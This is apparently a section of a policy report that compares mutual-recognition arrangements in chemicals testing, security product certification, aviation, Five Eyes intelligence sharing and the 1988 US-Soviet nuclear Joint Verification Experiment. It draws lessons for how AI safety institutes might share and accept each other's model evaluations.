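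The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves €309.5 million a year after costs, based on data from 2016 to 2018. An earlier estimate, for 2006 to 2008, was €177 million. About two-thirds of the savings come from pesticides, and the calculation is simple enough to check. Companies launch 11 new pesticides a year, so testing each of them once costs €236.5 million. They sell each one in 3.5 regions of the world on average. The OECD assumes that without the system, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data, and companies would have to produce it again:

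€236.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 = €206.9 million

The 35% figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from surveys of manufacturers, who benefit from the system, although the OECD considers it cautious. If regulators would reject only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million, still seven times the €8.4 million that the OECD counts as the programme's cost. But that cost covers only OECD staff and the time and travel of national delegates, not what countries spend on inspecting laboratories. The system probably pays for itself, even if the exact saving is doubtful. It also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

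Before costs are subtracted, around 99% of the savings come from tests that companies don't have to repeat. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to support the system, and governments don't have to argue about how to split testing costs.

### Security products: one broad agreement and a deeper one

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The manufacturer writes down what its product is supposed to do, then chooses and pays an approved laboratory to check it. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The process takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026).

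All members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept certificates issued by other members, but only some issue their own. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria portal's *News and Events*.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. Higher levels require more evidence about how the manufacturer designed the product and, usually, more determined attempts to break it. Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL 4, but in September 2014 they replaced that arrangement with a narrower one. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* sets out its scope, which is generally limited to EAL 2. Members recognise some work above that, up to EAL 4, but only if the laboratory tested the product against a "collaborative Protection Profile" (Common Criteria portal's *Certified Products*).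 Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write these profiles together, and each lists the requirements for one type of product.

The CCRA sought to deepen its members' cooperation by narrowing what they recognised. Its management committee's *Vision Statement* called for comparable, reproducible results at a level that all members could achieve. Without a shared profile, two manufacturers could both obtain EAL 4 for similar products after laboratories had checked quite different claims. According to the CCRA, all members supported shared profiles when they met in Paris in 2012, but two objected to the EAL 2 limit for everything else. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, saw wider threats to the goal of a global standard, including the standard's rigidity, the speed of technical change and the militarisation of cyberspace.

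A 2026 German certificate shows how much recognition a product can lose abroad. The country's cybersecurity agency certified a chip for identity documents at EAL 4, with extra analysis of how well it resists highly skilled attackers (BSI, 2026). The chip also has the European Union's "High" rating. But under the CCRA, recognition covers only the parts of the evaluation up to EAL 2, so a member outside Europe doesn't have to accept the most demanding part of the work.

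European governments had a deeper agreement of their own. Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), eight countries recognised certificates up to EAL 4, and higher ones in agreed technical fields. Viou (2026) gives smart cards and devices with secure casings as examples of those fields. A certification body had to prove that it was competent before its certificates counted:

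- existing members watched it carry out a certification;
- every member had to agree to accept it;
- it needed further proof of competence for the higher levels;
- at least two experienced members were to reassess it, if possible every five years.

Members could also opt out of parts of the arrangement. They could refuse a certificate for a product that would protect classified information, and make separate deals about sensitive government systems. If members couldn't settle a dispute about a certificate, any of them could stop recognising it. A laboratory or government could share a manufacturer's secrets only with the manufacturer's written permission.

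The European Union has since used this agreement as the basis for a scheme under EU law. The scheme has issued certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A year later, the member states' own schemes had to stop issuing new ones, as the certification company atsec reports. Some of the cooperation needed no treaty. TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* describes how national schemes came to accept each other's audits of manufacturers' sites in practice.

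France and Germany later made a bilateral agreement, ANSSI's 2022 *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Cybersecurity Evaluation Certificates*, which covers quicker tests with a fixed amount of labour. The default is 25 working days for one person, plus ten if the tester has to examine encryption. The manufacturer may not change the product during the test, even to fix a bug. A country that requires a special method for a kind of product can refuse the other's certificates for it. Officials planned to meet twice a year to compare methods, and to consider after two years whether to check each other's work formally and admit other European countries.

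Both countries in this deal already ran fast testing programmes that were similar enough to compare. Neither could dictate terms to the other, and secrecy doesn't explain why the deal had only two members. An AI institute with a new kind of test could likewise start with the one partner that has a comparable test, and open the arrangement to others once both know that it works.

### Who keeps issuing certificates, and what they are worth

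In 2019 Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates but continued to accept those of other countries. The National Cyber Security Centre said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that few British customers or developers wanted certificates. New Zealand did the same in 2021 because its status as an issuer no longer matched the effort it was putting in. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) had 18 issuing schemes in both January 2019 and March 2023, though some had left and others had joined. Its total membership grew from 30 to 36 between January 2019 and August 2025.

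A country that only accepts certificates appears to be free-riding but does little damage, because manufacturers pay for the tests. It costs the issuing countries almost nothing and gives their manufacturers another market. An AI testing coalition that relies on taxpayers would have more trouble with members that only use the results.

Under mutual recognition, a careless evaluation in one country can also mislead buyers in dozens of others. Patel, who evaluated products at an American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, notes that researchers have found critical flaws in products certified at high levels. Other researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by making a small hole in its case and pushing a paperclip onto an internal wire. Part of the problem is that manufacturers choose their laboratory, so one that is too thorough may lose customers. Patel doesn't claim to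 know how common such failures are, and his direct experience is limited to one laboratory.

A certificate also covers only one version of a product, in one configuration. When the manufacturer releases a security fix, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep using software with a known flaw. The schemes have a procedure for extending certificates to updated products, but it takes longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

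### Aviation: when the trusted regulator failed

Aviation combines worldwide minimum standards with agreements between pairs of countries. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise another's certificate that an aircraft is fit to fly if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as those minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards and audits how well countries supervise aviation, but it doesn't test aircraft.

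The baseline lets an airliner registered in one country land in another. It doesn't require a country to approve a new foreign design for its own airlines, so countries that build aircraft have added bilateral agreements. Under these agreements, the manufacturer and its home regulator do most of the testing, and the partner's regulator then validates the result, doing varying amounts of its own checking.

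The agreement between the European Union and the United States took effect in May 2011. In AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says the agreement led his agency to become less and less involved in projects approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA led the certification of one such project, the Boeing 737 MAX, and EASA didn't itself review some parts that it later considered critical to safety, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency set to re-certify 737 MAX*.

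Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 (Fortune (2020)). China and the EU acted before the United States. A US congressional committee later found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", the US aviation regulator, which had let Boeing certify some of its own safety checks, Travel Weekly reports. European passengers had therefore depended on the trust that EASA, the EU regulator, placed in the FAA, and on the FAA's trust in Boeing. AI safety testing could develop the same dependence if one institute accepts results from a partner that relied on the developer's own tests.

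Europe kept the agreement but stopped taking American approval for granted. About 20 EASA experts worked on the MAX for about 20 months. They ran their own flight tests and simulator sessions, and reviewed the parts that EASA had previously left to the FAA. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA published its final approval. EASA promised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* to keep analysing any problems in operation.

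The loss of trust affected other aircraft too. Ky warned of a "very strong change" in the relationship as early as September 2019, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). In 2021 he told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and would also examine aircraft from Canada and Brazil more closely (Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*). Boeing's new 777X also faced questions. Aviation Week's *The Growing Regulatory Divide From The 737 MAX's Return* reports that several regulators suggested the MAX might need further changes, but only EASA published what it expected and by when.

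EASA could take back the work because it still had people who knew how to do it. An AI institute that left all cyber tests to a partner for five years might have nobody who could check them after a failure. It could keep its skills, at a modest cost, by repeating some of the partner's tests. If seven tests were faulty, repeating a random tenth of all the partner's tests would give the institute a 52% chance of picking at least one faulty test (1 − 0.9⁷), though it might still miss the fault.

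### Intelligence: whose permission does a partner need?

The Five Eyes alliance began as a secret bilateral agreement, later known as UKUSA, which British and American intelligence boards signed on 5 March 1946. They agreed to share nearly everything they learned by intercepting foreign communications. Canada made its own agreement with the United States in 1949, and by the mid-1950s the partners had formally brought in Australia and New Zealand. The British and American governments published the early documents in 2010.

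Each country's agencies collect and analyse intelligence themselves. The partners rely on common rules about who may see the material and how to protect it. No partner has to accept another's conclusions, and no outside laboratory or inspector checks them.

The Five Eyes rule most relevant to AI testing restricts passing material on. The 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain barred each from dealing with outsiders on communications intelligence unless the other agreed. Under the broader practice, which British courts call the "control principle," a country that receives intelligence may not disclose it without the supplier's permission, even to another of the five partners. If the United States gives a report to Britain alone, Britain can't forward it to Canada without asking, although the United States can clear a report for all five from the start.

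Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive AI reports through Five Eyes channels. Suppose the American testing centre warned AISI about an unreleased model and allowed only AISI to see the warning. AISI couldn't tell Canada until the Americans agreed, even if Canadian hospitals were in danger. Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by sometimes adding a less sensitive version to a report, below a marked line, which the recipient may pass on without further permission. Testing institutes could do the same.

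When trust fell, the United States could share less with one partner without ending the intelligence-sharing group. In 1985, New Zealand's government turned away an American warship because it might have been carrying nuclear weapons. The United States then gave New Zealand less intelligence, but New Zealand stayed in the group and kept working with the other members.

A court can also force a partner government to break the rule. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee at Guantánamo Bay. The government had argued that publication would make the United States less willing to share intelligence. The court took into account that an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament passed a law in 2013 that made such disclosures harder to obtain.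 An AI institute's promise of secrecy likewise depends on its country's courts and legislature, so a developer or a foreign government may want to know what those bodies can force the institute to reveal.

### A joint measurement between rivals

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured two nuclear explosions together, one in Nevada and one in Soviet Kazakhstan. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, both sides took measurements at both sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. The 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

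Each government had its own measurements of the same explosion, so neither had to trust the other's. They also needed to agree on only one quantity. Rivals could do the same in AI by running the same questions on the same open-weight model and comparing their scores, which would reveal problems with their methods without exposing either side's best models.

Bucknall and colleagues also mention that, in the early 1960s, the United States unilaterally shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States gained from fewer Soviet accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

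### Did the expected pairs appear?

| Case | Who tests | Who must accept the result | Who checks the testers | What is excluded | What happened when trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Manufacturers or laboratories they pay | 45 governments | National inspectors | Clinical data and the decision to approve a chemical | Governments wrote laboratory rules after fraud in the 1970s |
| Security products | Laboratories that manufacturers pay | 36 members, mostly up to EAL 2, and more in Europe | National certification bodies, which other members assess | Other versions and configurations of the product | Members narrowed recognition to what they could compare |
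| Aviation | The manufacturer and its home regulator | ICAO members for fitness to fly; bilateral partners validate designs | ICAO audits and the partner's regulator | The partner's right to set extra conditions | EASA did its own assessment and kept the agreement |
| Five Eyes | Each country's own agencies | Nobody | The partners, through common security rules | Passing material on without consent | The United States gave New Zealand less |
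| Joint Verification Experiment | Both rivals | Nobody | Each side, with its own measurements | Everything except the size of the explosion | Distrust was the reason for the experiment |

The Five Eyes has stayed at five members for about 70 years, which supports the prediction from theories of clubs and alliances that secrecy favours small groups. But the group began as a pair, and its record also shows that a pair can grow if the founders admit members one at a time and each country decides what it shares.

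Another prediction was that a coalition's commitments would weaken as it grew, while two members signed a more demanding agreement. The CCRA did narrow what all its members must recognise. However, the European group with more demanding commitments had eight members and existed before the change. France and Germany are a better example of a pair, though they made their agreement for a new and faster type of test.

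Aviation fits the prediction that pairs form where a few parties control what everyone needs, because the countries that build most large airliners have bilateral agreements about them. The evidence fits less well with the prediction that, after a breach, a coalition would suspend an unreliable member, or a pair would take over if the coalition couldn't. After the MAX crashes, Europe kept the United States as a partner but checked more of its work. The United States also continued a reduced form of cooperation with New Zealand.

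By contrast, almost none of the conditions that favor a bilateral deal apply to chemical testing. Many laboratories can do the tests, companies pay for them, and leaked data would rarely endanger national security. As the theory would suggest, the coalition has grown instead of breaking up. Still, five well-known cases are not a strict test of the theory. They can't show how often such arrangements fail, and similar ones that collapsed early may have left little trace.

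### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mutual recognition works best where the parties have already agreed how to test. The OECD's guidelines describe how a laboratory should carry out a study. AI institutes have only the Network's first guidance on automated tests, and in its pilot they got different scores even on school maths.

Even the Common Criteria do not cover new technology well. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people involved in security products and found that about 46% agreed that certification was difficult because their type of product had no approved profile. One respondent pointed out that no method existed for products that deliver some of their security from the cloud.

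Searching for unknown weaknesses is even harder to standardise. Patel notes that a standard can prescribe how evaluators search, form hypotheses and test them, but it can't ensure that they find an unknown flaw. The result depends on the evaluator's skill and the time available. Tests for dangerous AI abilities have the same problem, so institutes could sensibly accept each other's scores on a fixed set of questions long before they accept a partner's finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

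AI models also change faster than these systems can react. EASA spent about 20 months on one aircraft, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A certificate that took a year would describe a model that few people still used. The Franco-German tests are closer to the right speed, because five people could do 25 days' work in a week. But their ban on changing a product during the test would have stopped OpenAI from strengthening its safeguards while AISI was testing them.

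Aviation is the closest comparison because, like AI, it has few leading developers, with Boeing and Airbus building most of the world's large airliners. Europe had two advantages in dealing with Boeing that Britain lacks with American AI companies. EASA could legally keep the MAX out of service in Europe, and because Airbus needs American approval just as Boeing needs Europe's, each regulator had something the other side wanted. AISI can't block a release, and no British company makes a model that the United States needs to test as urgently as Britain needs to test American ones.

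Most AI developers also currently have little to gain from mutual recognition. If a government rejects foreign data, a pesticide manufacturer has to pay for a second test, whereas an AI developer can usually decline to be tested again. Developers would have more to gain if several large markets made testing compulsory.
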